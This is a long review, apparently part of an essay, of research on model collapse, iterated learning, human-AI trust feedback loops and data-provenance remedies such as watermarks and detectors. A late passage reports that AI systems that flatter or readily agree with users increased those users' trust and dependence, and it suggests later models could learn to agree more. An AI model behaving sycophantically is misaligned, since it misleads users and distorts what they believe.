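Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some concern a rise in average error, whether slight, disastrous or unlimited. Others concern lost variety, vanished rare cases, invented content, or extra data that helps less than it should. In one case, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another used the same graph to argue that collapse could be avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

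Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions unrealistically assume developers delete all their earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Rare cases and invented content matter most to whether errors survive, and a measure of average error can easily miss changes in both.

### How little real data is enough?

Several recent results suggest that a small supply of real data prevents complete collapse. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a collection that grows by a mixed batch of real and generated data in each round. The model can't tell which is which. They proved that its estimate converges on the truth exactly when

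$$\sum_{t} r_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_t} = \infty$$

where $r_t$ is the real share of batch $t$, $n_t$ is the batch's size, and $N_t$ is the size of the whole collection once it includes that batch. Any fixed real share above zero satisfies this condition. With batches of equal size, even a share that shrinks like $1/\log t$ does, although one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ does not.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If the real share is a constant $r$ below one half, their equations imply that the squared error shrinks roughly as $t^{-2r}$.

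| Real share of each batch | Growth in the collection needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | about 2 times |
| 25% | about 4 times |
| 10% | about 32 times |
| 5% | about 1,000 times |

In theory, a developer with 5% real data would avoid collapse, but an error might take far too long to disappear. The proof covers a simple bell-shaped distribution, and an experiment with an image model showed a similar pattern.

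*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) found that about 5% real data per generation kept 95% of the original diversity in a simulation with 1,000 items of knowledge. An image model trained on handwritten digits needed about 10% real data to keep drawing all 30 kinds of digit. With no real data, it ended up drawing only one kind.

The 5% figure shouldn't be carried over to larger systems, because the number of real examples probably matters more than their share. If diversity means the chance that two random samples differ, a standard result from population genetics says that $m$ real samples per round preserve about

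$$\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of it. The simulation drew 200 samples per generation, so 5% is ten real samples, and the formula gives 95%. But an overall measure like this says little about rare facts. With ten real samples per round, a fact that appears in one real sample out of 1,000 would enter directly only about once in 100 rounds.

The same reasoning helps explain a surprising result in *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025). In some simple statistical models, adding one new outside example in every round of retraining can prevent collapse, however many examples the model generates itself. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described this as adding one human-made data point to an AI's training data, which leaves out that a new example is added each round. Recovery takes longer as the number of generated examples grows, and Jangjoo and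 colleagues caution that large neural networks work in a very different regime.

Their long-run formula gives the probability of ending up with parameters $\theta$:

$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)^{2u}\, e^{-2m\,D(q,\theta)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of outside examples per round, $D(q,\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits the source of those examples, and $p_0$ is the model's prior, meaning its bias before training on the data. $u$ is 1 if training uses the prior and 0 if it doesn't. With no outside examples, a prior can still prevent collapse in some cases, but the model then settles on what the prior favours, so it keeps some variety without becoming more accurate.

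Two other theoretical results seem to conflict but can both be true, because a model may stop improving as its training data grows without getting worse from one generation to the next. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a model stays within a bounded distance of a stable state once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

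Deleting a model's own text from its training data doesn't fully solve the problem, even if the developer has a record of everything the model wrote. Suppose the model once guessed, correctly, that a sealant lasts ten years. If that sentence later appears in the training data, it could be a copy of the guess or a new observation. Deleting it might remove a true claim from the data, but keeping it might count a guess as evidence. *Language Generation with Replay* studies this problem in an abstract setting, where a program must learn to produce valid new sentences from examples. When the program's old outputs return among the examples, it can still eventually succeed for any countable collection of possible languages. In some cases, however, there is no longer a fixed number of examples that guarantees success, even for a particular language.

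### Falling back on the prior

Iterated learning is a chain in which each learner learns from data that the previous one produced. Researchers first used it to study how human languages change. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if the learners follow Bayes' rule and share a prior, their beliefs converge on that prior, whatever the first learner saw. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people showed the same pattern. Each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations they settled on a straight line sloping upwards, even when the original relationship was quite different.

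The sealant shows how this works. Suppose that every model gives the true claim, "ten years", a prior probability of 0.3 and the false claim, "30 years", a probability of 0.7. It might lean this way because other sealants last 30 years. Each model sees one statement, which agrees with its author's belief 80% of the time. If the statement is "ten years", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ten years}) = \frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.2} \approx 0.63$$

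If the statement is "30 years", the result is about 0.10. The model then adopts one of the claims at random, with these probabilities, and writes a statement for the next model. If $x_t$ is the probability that model $t$ adopts the true claim, then

$$x_{t+1} \approx 0.20 + 0.32\,x_t$$

The first model learns from a source that is always correct, so $x_0 = 1$. The table also shows what happens if each model always adopts the more probable claim instead of choosing at random.

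| Model in the chain | True claim, chosen at random | True claim, likeliest claim chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Long run | 0.30 | 0.50 |

By the third model, almost none of the original knowledge remains. Each model reasoned correctly from its training data but did not account for who had written it.

More data slows this process. If every model were trained on ten statements instead of one, it would take about 60 models rather than three to bring the probability down to 0.32, but the probability would still end at 0.30.

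Choosing the most likely claim has less predictable effects. With one statement, each model copies it, because even a single statement for "ten years" outweighs that claim's lower prior. The prior then has no effect, and the two claims end up equally common. If the true claim's prior were below 0.2, one statement would never be enough for a model to adopt it, and the true claim would disappear at once. With ten statements and the original prior of 0.3, the true claim ends up at about 0.16, about half its prior, so choosing the most likely claim can exaggerate a prior rather than reproduce it.

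### Language models in a chain

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this theory to language models. They proved that, under idealised conditions, learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis converge on one that the prior favours. (In the small sealant example, random statements keep bringing the other claim back, so the chain never settles completely.)

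They also added a step in which each learner uses its belief in a task before teaching the next learner. If the task rules out some hypotheses, the chain converges on one that the prior favours among those that remain. Testing a real sealant for 15 years could rule out "ten years" or "30 years", so the models' shared leaning towards 30 would no longer decide the outcome. Without such a step, repetition helps only if the models already favour the correct answer.

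Ren and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. In one task, a model saw examples of objects that did or did not switch on a light, inferred a rule, and wrote new examples for the next model. The results supported the theory's predictions. However, the models in this task learned from examples in a prompt rather than through retraining.

Guo, Wu and Yiu retrained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B over ten generations, starting from 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 new passages, and the team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Using a fresh copy each time matches the theory's assumption that every learner starts with the same prior.

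The clearest effect on errors was in grammar. Rare irregular verbs became regular, so "wrung" had turned into "wringed" by the third generation, while the very common "went" mostly survived. By the tenth generation, irregular forms had declined by 43%. Training on the original text would have corrected these errors, which follow from the models' tendency to favor regular patterns. The rarest quarter of sentence structures also kept only 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

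The team mainly measured compositionality, here the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In Llama 2, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary collapse should only make text worse, whereas iterated learning first makes language more regular and then makes it degenerate if it doesn't have to be used for communication. In a second run that began with artificially regular text, compositionality also rose slightly before it fell, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of irregularities from the original text.

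The two runs ended close together, at 0.31 and 0.33. The team takes this as a sign of convergence on the prior, but the evidence is weak because the unfiltered score was still falling steeply at the end of the first run. It would take more generations to see where the score settles.

Rerunning a chain from the beginning can help distinguish drift from iterated learning. Under drift, different claims should come to dominate in different runs, as different streamers did in Druck and Smith's search simulation. Under iterated learning, all the runs should move towards the same prior, even from different starting texts. Neither process requires a growing preference for model-like text.

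### What publication rules preserve

Guo and colleagues also tested whether filtering the text between generations would help. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made almost no difference, and compositionality still fell to 0.33. Keeping the 70% that scored best for answering questions, coherence and ease of summarising left compositionality at 0.48 and limited the loss of irregular verbs to 15%.

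The scores came from Llama 2 13B, a larger relative of one of the models in the chain, and a check with a model from another family gave the same overall result. A model judge can therefore preserve useful structure. But the scores measured how clearly and consistently a passage communicated its content, not whether it was true.

Riis's theory explains why the rule for choosing text matters. His artificial authors predict each word from a few earlier ones and publish into a shared collection that later authors learn from. If they publish whatever their models generate, the collection gradually loses any pattern that takes a longer memory to reproduce. For example, the end of a long article might no longer agree with a table near the beginning.

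Riis proves that structure extending beyond the writers' short memory survives if the publication rule requires it, for example by rejecting articles with contradictions. In a simulation with a five-symbol alphabet, the amount of this structure fell almost to zero over 40 generations without such a rule, but levelled off well above zero with one.

The rule doesn't have to reward truth. When Riis ran a similar process on Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, a filter removed continuations that would soon leave the model with no familiar phrase to build on. The text ran longer but became more repetitive. A rule that rewarded model-like prose could preserve that style as effectively as a proof checker preserves correct proofs.

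Even a good standard for publication can remove useful material. If people publish only finished proofs and working programs, later models can imitate the results but train on fewer of the failed attempts that would help them learn to find mistakes. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave exactly like these simple authors, but the contrast between random and quality filtering in Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests a similar conclusion.

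### Fluent medical reports that miss the disease

Medicine is a good field for studying the effects on rare facts because unusual findings are often the important ones. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on synthetic medical text. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model and was trained only on text from the previous generation.

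One test used 790 clinical notes. The table shows how many different medical terms the notes contained and how well the models predicted real notes.

| Notes | Different medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 440 |
| Generation 4 | 222 | 787 |

In a separate test on radiology reports, the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures by the fourth generation, but common diagnoses such as pneumonia remained. The models also assigned increasingly high probability to their own synthetic text, so a developer who tested them only on similar text would have seen an improvement.

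A more varied vocabulary can also be misleading. When Qwen3 8B trained on notes about glaucoma, its vocabulary more than tripled, but many of the new words were irrelevant to medicine, and terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

The most worrying result came from a model that wrote reports on chest X-rays. Every generation saw the same 9,781 real images, but trained on reports by its predecessor. The share of reports that said "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to nearly zero. Invented findings stayed at around 20%, so most of the new errors were omissions. (The study's figures for collapsed lungs contradict one another.)

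Training rewarded the model for matching the previous report, whether or not that report matched the image, so the real images didn't act as an outside check. Good evidence does little to correct a model if the answer it has to learn is wrong. If the earlier model had missed a fracture, for example, a new model that reported it would have scored worse.

Doctors also edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. They had to rewrite 57% of the content from the first generation and about 88% from the third and fourth.

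Mixing in real data improved the text less than the theoretical results might suggest. Without real reports, one model's vocabulary fell from 3,611 words to 62. When a quarter of the training reports were real, the final vocabulary was only 43 words with random mixing and 93 with a quality filter. The generated text had a perplexity of about 1.5, so nearly every word was predictable. The theories usually assume models reproduce rare and common cases in proportion. A generator that almost always outputs the most likely words breaks that assumption, and a modest amount of real data may not compensate.

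He and colleagues deliberately created a closed system with no medical review between generations. The tests that used only synthetic text are more extreme than a hospital archive, which would still contain doctors' own notes. The models also did not choose which reports to train on. The study is therefore strong evidence that repeated copying can remove rare findings, but not evidence of a trust loop.

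### Progress on tests and errors outside them

Leading models kept improving quickly through 2026, even though AI-written text had become common on the web. Turgeman and Tirer also note this progress. It is good evidence against a general collapse and fits the findings about accumulated data and careful filtering.

Progress on benchmarks is much stronger evidence about the errors they check than about the errors they don't. A benchmark needs questions with known answers, and developers can often use the same kinds of answers to correct a model during training. Progress is therefore easiest to see where outside checks are most plentiful.

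Even if a benchmark includes some obscure facts, its overall score can hide new errors about them. Suppose 50 of its 5,000 questions are about obscure facts, and a new model gets five more of these wrong than the old one did. This lowers its score by 0.1 percentage points, and 50 extra correct answers in mathematics would more than make up for it. To detect the change, a developer would have to report the score on the obscure questions separately and ask every new version the same ones. Five extra mistakes out of 50 could also be chance, so a useful test would need many more obscure questions.

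## Echo chambers and double-counted evidence

In most repeated-training experiments, information moves only from each model to the next. Outside the laboratory, people learn from models and models learn from people, so a belief can return to whoever first held it. Whether this loop locks in an error depends on how much people and models trust each other and how they treat outside evidence.

### Missing voices and distrusted voices

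C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes *epistemic bubbles*, which leave out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, from *echo chambers*, which exclude and discredit them. Pollock's *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* explains that people in an echo chamber may still hear opposing opinions but have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Nguyen argues that exposure to evidence can therefore burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

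Not everyone distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers in the same way. According to *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble*, the philosopher Anderson thinks that people in epistemic bubbles are also liable to resist correction.

By Nguyen's definitions, a quality filter creates a bubble. If the filter discards the manufacturer's data sheet about the sealant, the model never trains on the correct figure of ten years, but it hasn't learned to distrust data sheets. A trust loop would push the model towards an echo chamber, because each version would give less weight to writing unlike its own.

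Showing the model the missing data sheet would help distinguish a bubble from an echo chamber. In a bubble, the data sheet should change the model's answer as easily as a chatbot-style article with the same fact would. In an echo chamber, the data sheet would have less effect than the article. When Wan and colleagues gave models conflicting passages, the models mostly followed the more relevant one, which looks more like a bubble. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues taught models were harder to dislodge, but a belief can be hard to change even if the model doesn't distrust other sources.

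### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also become too confident without distrusting anyone. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) studied the failure to allow for repetition in what one hears, which they called *persuasion bias*.

Suppose the sealant lasts either 10 or 30 years, equally likely at first, and each report is right 80% of the time. One report of "30 years" raises the probability of 30 years to 80%. If five independent reports all say "30 years", the odds are $4^5$, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability is 99.9%. But if the other four are copies of the first, the probability is still 80%, and a reader who doesn't notice the copying will wrongly put it at 99.9%.

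DeMarzo and colleagues showed that persuasion bias gives well-connected people more influence over a group's opinions than their accuracy justifies. A chatbot that answers millions of people could have similar influence. If some of them publish its answer, the next model may treat their pages as separate evidence. This double counting can occur without a trust loop, because it doesn't require the model to favour any style of writing.

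### A threshold for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues turned double counting into a mathematical model of people and an AI system learning from each other. Each round goes like this:

1. Every agent measures an unknown quantity, such as the life of a sealant, with some random error.
2. It averages all its own measurements into a *private belief*.
3. It hears other agents' *combined beliefs* from the previous round.
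4. It merges these with its private belief, giving more weight to beliefs held with more confidence. The result is its new combined belief.

Agents share only their combined beliefs, so nobody can tell how much of another agent's confidence comes from new measurements. Let one measurement be worth one unit of confidence. After $t$ rounds, an agent's private belief has confidence $p_t = t$, and its combined belief has confidence $q_t$. For all the agents together,

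$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

where $W$ is the *trust matrix*. Its entry $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s stated confidence. At 0, it ignores agent $j$. At 1, it takes the stated confidence at face value. At 0.1, it treats a belief supposedly based on 100 measurements as if it were based on ten. If $\hat\mu$ is the private estimate and $\hat\nu$ the combined one, then

$$\hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{p_{t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}}$$

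The outcome depends on the *spectral radius* of $W$, the size of its largest eigenvalue. This is the factor by which confidence eventually grows or shrinks each round. If it is below 1, recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate converges on the truth, but if it is above 1, recycled confidence keeps growing and at least some estimates never reach the truth.

The theorem as printed makes this claim about the private estimate $\hat\mu$, but the proof uses the combined estimate $\hat\nu$. The printed version must be a slip, because the average of an agent's own unbiased measurements always approaches the truth, whoever the agent trusts.

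For one AI system and $N-1$ users who don't talk to each other, let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each user and $\lambda_2$ each user's trust in the AI. When the users' confidence goes to the AI and back, it is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

The spectral radius is the square root of this number, so one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. With 100 users and one AI, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that larger groups don't automatically cross it, because people may give each member of a large group less weight.

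A simplified version shows how quickly the double counting grows. Suppose 100 users each make one measurement per round. The AI makes none, but it pools their beliefs and replies within the same round. A user's confidence is then $q_t = t + 100\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q_{t-1}$.

| Round | Measurements by one user | Measurements by all users | User's confidence, trust weights of 0.05 | User's confidence, trust weights of 0.2 |
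|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 4 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 6 | 453 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 13 | 466,030 |

By round ten with the higher trust, each user is as confident as if 466,030 measurements supported the shared belief, although the whole group has made only 1,000. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while recycled confidence quadruples every round, so each round's measurements have only a quarter of the weight of the previous round's in the final belief.

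But the resulting error may be small. If single measurements have a standard deviation of two years, the group's permanent error in this example is typically about two months. Under the theorem, an estimate with any lasting error counts as false, however slight the error.

A wrong first estimate is more dangerous. Suppose the true figure is 10 years, but in the first round the AI tells everyone it is 30, with the confidence that 100 measurements would justify. From then on, the AI only pools the users' beliefs. With trust weights of 0.2, the group's belief settles at about 28 years, even though every measurement is unbiased. With weights of 0.05, the early mistake fades, and by round five it adds less than a month to the estimate.

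These users never realise that the AI is repeating their own beliefs back to them. If they did, they could subtract their earlier contribution. They also never lose trust in the AI, however often their measurements contradict it. An extension in the appendix lets trust vary slowly over time, but the agents still don't learn whom to trust. In this model, steady outside evidence can be too weak to correct an error, which supports premise 5. The model doesn't test premise 4, because the loop doesn't increase trust.

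### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions on four topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", also GPT-4.1 Nano, which based its answers on the agents' own opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. Eight runs gave similar results.

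The instructions may explain much of this. The authority had to pick one of the existing opinions, and the agents were told that it had expertise and that they should take an unambiguous stance. Repeated copying in a group of 100 reduces variety by chance alone, and the demand for a clear stance could push opinions to the extremes. The agents also received no new evidence, and the topics were matters of opinion, so the simulation shows how agreement can spread through a shared adviser but doesn't test whether measurements could correct a false belief.

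For evidence from real users, the team used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree, and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread across it. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Overall, diversity on the main measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rise also appeared on two of the other five measures. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have found more varied uses for the models, which would work against lock-in. When the analysis covered all concepts instead of just the value-laden ones, diversity fell for both models.

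The more distinctive finding is that the trend in the main measure of diversity turned downward after all three of the site's switches to a new model version that the team could study. Diversity might start to fall faster at those points if new versions had learned from recent users and were passing common ideas back to them. A separate analysis followed heavy users and adjusted for factors such as language and time. All six measures pointed downward after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and the change in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

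This is weak evidence for lock-in because it rests on only three dates, and other things may have changed around the same time. People can also ask about a narrower range of subjects without changing their minds about any of them. The analysis didn't test whether users' beliefs were true, or whether the new versions had learned from conversations like these.

### People who learn from a biased AI

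A controlled experiment gives better evidence that an AI system can pass an error to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

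New participants then judged 300 sets, seeing the classifier's answer to each after giving their own. The share of "sad" answers rose from 50% before this to 61% by the last block of trials. The 61% counts only their first answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias rather than copied individual answers.

The classifier exaggerated the original bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. But when they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it classified every face as "sad". Always giving the more common answer was the best strategy because the faces offered no useful pattern to learn.

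The experiment also tested how much the source's label mattered by sometimes misleading participants about whose answers they saw.

| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | "Sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Other people | AI | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| Other people | Another person | 11.3% | no significant rise |

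People changed their answers much more often when they thought the advice came from AI, whether or not it did. In the lock-in model, the label raised $\lambda_2$. But bias also rose when participants thought the AI was a person, so the label wasn't the only cause.

AI advice can also make people more accurate. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while one that overestimated by about 25 points made them slightly biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. People who don't notice what they have learned from an AI are unlikely to discount it when they pass it on.

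The bias also spread in a more realistic setting. At first, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time. This rose to 38% after they saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The figure didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

Glickman and Sharot replicated the dot and image results in follow-up experiments. No independent team appears to have repeated the face experiment. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test in which stereotypes could reverse as well as grow.

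The paper calls this a feedback loop, but the experiment never retrained the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced. It therefore shows a bias growing as it passes from people to a classifier and then to other people, but doesn't show it growing again in a second round. The experiment also concerns judgements about images, so it isn't direct evidence about model-like text.

### When trust itself is learned

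Real people and models might stop trusting a source that keeps getting things wrong. This would protect them if they checked the source against measurements. If they checked it only against their own beliefs, they would repeat Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge and take a shared error as evidence that the source is reliable.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose that a source is either always right or always wrong, and a model gives it a probability $r$ of being right. If the source makes a claim that the model already believes with probability $c$, Bayes' rule changes its trust to

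$$r' = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r + (1-c)(1-r)}$$

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the false claim that the sealant lasts 30 years, and 10% to the true figure of ten. It starts with 60% trust in each of two sources. The contractor's article gives 30 years, so the model's trust in it rises to 93%. The data sheet gives ten years, so trust in it falls to 14%, while confidence in the false figure falls only from 90% to 86%. If the data sheet then makes a claim on which the model has no view, the model will assign that claim a probability of only 14%, and so believe the opposite of what the accurate source says.

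This can happen without any desire to protect a belief. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes the same reversal in a Bayesian model by Olsson, in which agents use their own beliefs to judge sources. Groups with opposing views then become stable, because each can treat the other's evidence as support for its own side. Learning whom to trust can make an agent less accurate, since an agent with fixed, moderate trust eventually finds the truth if its source is right more often than not.

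Distrust can also block evidence when people share data instead of opinions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes a model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which an agent hears about an experimental result $E$ that bears on a hypothesis $H$. Its new belief is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P_f(E) + P(H\mid \text{not } E)\,\bigl(1-P_f(E)\bigr)$$

where $P_f(E)$ is the agent's confidence that the reported result really occurred. This confidence falls as the gap between the two agents' beliefs widens. Once it drops to what the agent would have expected without the report, the report has no effect. If it drops further, the report pushes the agent the other way. In one version of the model, agents simply ignore reports at that point. An outside check can therefore fail if a learner distrusts whoever carried it out.

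Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how many agents learn whom to trust at once. Each agent gives yes-or-no opinions on a set of issues and keeps a separate trust score for every other agent. When an agent disagrees with one it trusts, it changes either its opinion or its trust, whichever it is less sure of. In eight simulations of 400 agents each, opinions and trust started random, and the agents ended up in two camps that trusted their own members and distrusted the other side.

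The team then tested whether a language model changes its trust in a similar way. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna an opinion on a mild topic, such as whether education should be difficult, along with another agent's past statements. They asked how likely the agent's judgement was to be sound, then asked again after the agent made a new statement. The model's trust moved in the direction the theory predicted in 86% of 712 cases, generally rising after agreement and falling after disagreement.

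This is the closest these studies come to showing a trust loop's central step, in which agreement increases trust. But the evidence comes from one model at a low reasoning setting, and its trust changed within a prompt rather than through training. The model was also judging an individual agent, not a style of writing. And trusting someone who agrees with you is often reasonable if you have good grounds for your own opinion.

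Caticha and colleagues also gave their simulated agents group labels that carried no information about the issues. If enough agents overestimated their agreement with their own group, trust came to follow the labels, sometimes even when the groups' opinions didn't differ. The team suggests that self-preference could divide people and AI systems in this way, but did not test this. The agents had no outside evidence, so the simulation doesn't show whether measurements could have prevented the split.

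People's trust can also grow with agreement. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems that flatter or readily agree with users increased those users' trust and dependence. According to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, participants rated such systems as more trustworthy than others and no less objective. Because developers train models on users' ratings, later versions could learn to agree more. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar cycle between chatbots and vulnerable users, but as a framework rather than an experimental finding.

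If agreement raises trust, a group could cross the lock-in threshold. Suppose the 100 users and the AI start with trust weights of 0.08, below the threshold, and the AI again begins by saying "30 years". If agreement raises the weights to 0.12 after the first round, the group's belief settles at about 18.6 years. If the same rise comes after the tenth round, the early mistake has mostly faded, and the group's belief ends up only a few weeks away from the true value of ten years. Growing trust therefore does the most harm when it comes before the evidence has had time to correct the error.

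## Ways to break the loop

The argument that a trust loop could lock in errors needs all five of its premises, so making any one false would defeat it. In practice, most remedies only weaken a premise, and each uses computing power, discards useful text or requires human work.

### Knowing where text came from

If developers knew which texts models had written, they could control how much of that text enters training, which would weaken premise 1. A *watermark* is a detectable pattern that a model adds to text as it writes. In one common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. A person who doesn't know the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word text. Fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain at least 140 by chance, so a text with that many almost certainly came from the model.

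Watermarks can't identify text from models whose developers don't use them, and rewording a text can remove the mark. Watermarking may also change what a model says. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports changes in the safety and helpfulness of seven models, including changes that measures of text quality don't detect. It proposes generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the best one, which multiplies the computation needed for each answer. For images, *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained on watermarked pictures also produces pictures with the watermark. If text watermarks also survived training, developers could trace model output through a second generation of models.

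A watermark detector has to become more accurate as human text becomes rarer. In *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2026) studied a program that uses a mixture of real samples and its own earlier output to estimate how common different items are. If a batch has $n$ samples and a share $\alpha$ of them is real, perfect labels showing which samples are real make the batch as informative as about $n\alpha$ real samples. Without labels, it is usually only as informative as about $n\alpha^2$ real samples, because the program's own output adds noise but no information. The table applies their formulas to a detector that mislabels 5% of human text and 5% of generated text.

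| Human share of a million texts | Worth without labels | Worth with the detector | Worth with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | about 64,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 18 | 1,000 |

The detector recovers most of the value when 10% of the data is human, but less than 2% of it when the human share is 0.1%. Kanabar and Gastpar prove that as the human share shrinks towards zero, watermarks can't improve the estimate much unless the detector's miss rate shrinks too.

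The English web is still mostly human-written, so detection would help less there. If 70% of pages are human-written, and a detector catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text, a million pages would be worth as much as about 600,000 human-written ones. They would be worth 490,000 without the detector and 700,000 with perfect labels.

Deleting every page that this detector flags would lower the AI share from 30% to about 11%, but would also remove 31,500 human-written pages. It would remove a far larger share of the human text on pages that mix English with another language, where false alarms are much more common. It would also delete AI-written pages that were correct, and leave any errors that people had picked up from a chatbot and restated in their own words.

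Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used a detector to decide how often to sample each text for training. A human text that the detector wrongly rates as likely machine-generated is therefore sampled less often, but not necessarily excluded. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on mixtures of human and model-written text without labels showing which was which. The method prevented collapse and improved performance when there was enough human text.

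Drayson and colleagues also found that how a model picks its words can matter a great deal. After nine rounds of training only on its own continuations, SmolLM2's perplexity on real text rose from 13.4 to 90.2 when it always chose the most likely word, but only to 14.8 when it sampled words in proportion to their probabilities. The same change helped GPT-2 less, and slightly more cautious sampling worked better for that model.

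*Provenance records* show who wrote a text, when, and with what tools. Even the date alone is useful, because nearly all text archived before ChatGPT's launch is human-written. But an archive that stops in 2022 lacks newer information, such as the data sheet for a sealant reformulated in 2025. Records also often disappear when someone copies the text.

Developers can also record what their own models write so they can keep it out of training data. Yarin Gal, who worked on the best-known model collapse study, told Communications of the ACM that companies need to avoid training on synthetic data they generated themselves. But a company's record doesn't cover other companies' models, and it can't show whether a matching sentence was copied from the model or arrived at independently.

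### Screening whole collections

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for estimating how much of a text collection is synthetic without knowing where any of it came from. The program measures the variety of the vocabulary, the number of rare word sequences, and how closely three small language models' estimates of the text's predictability match. It then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of text known to be human.

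The contamination that curators miss is the kind that reads well. A person can spot repetitive nonsense, but not a fluent roofing article with one wrong number. SynthSentry's ranking test didn't include such text, because its synthetic material came from repetitive hand-written templates. Vocabulary variety alone ranked those collections better than the full score did (correlation 0.97 compared with 0.93). A separate evaluation did distinguish text written by four small models from human text, but each test used only 12 documents of each kind.

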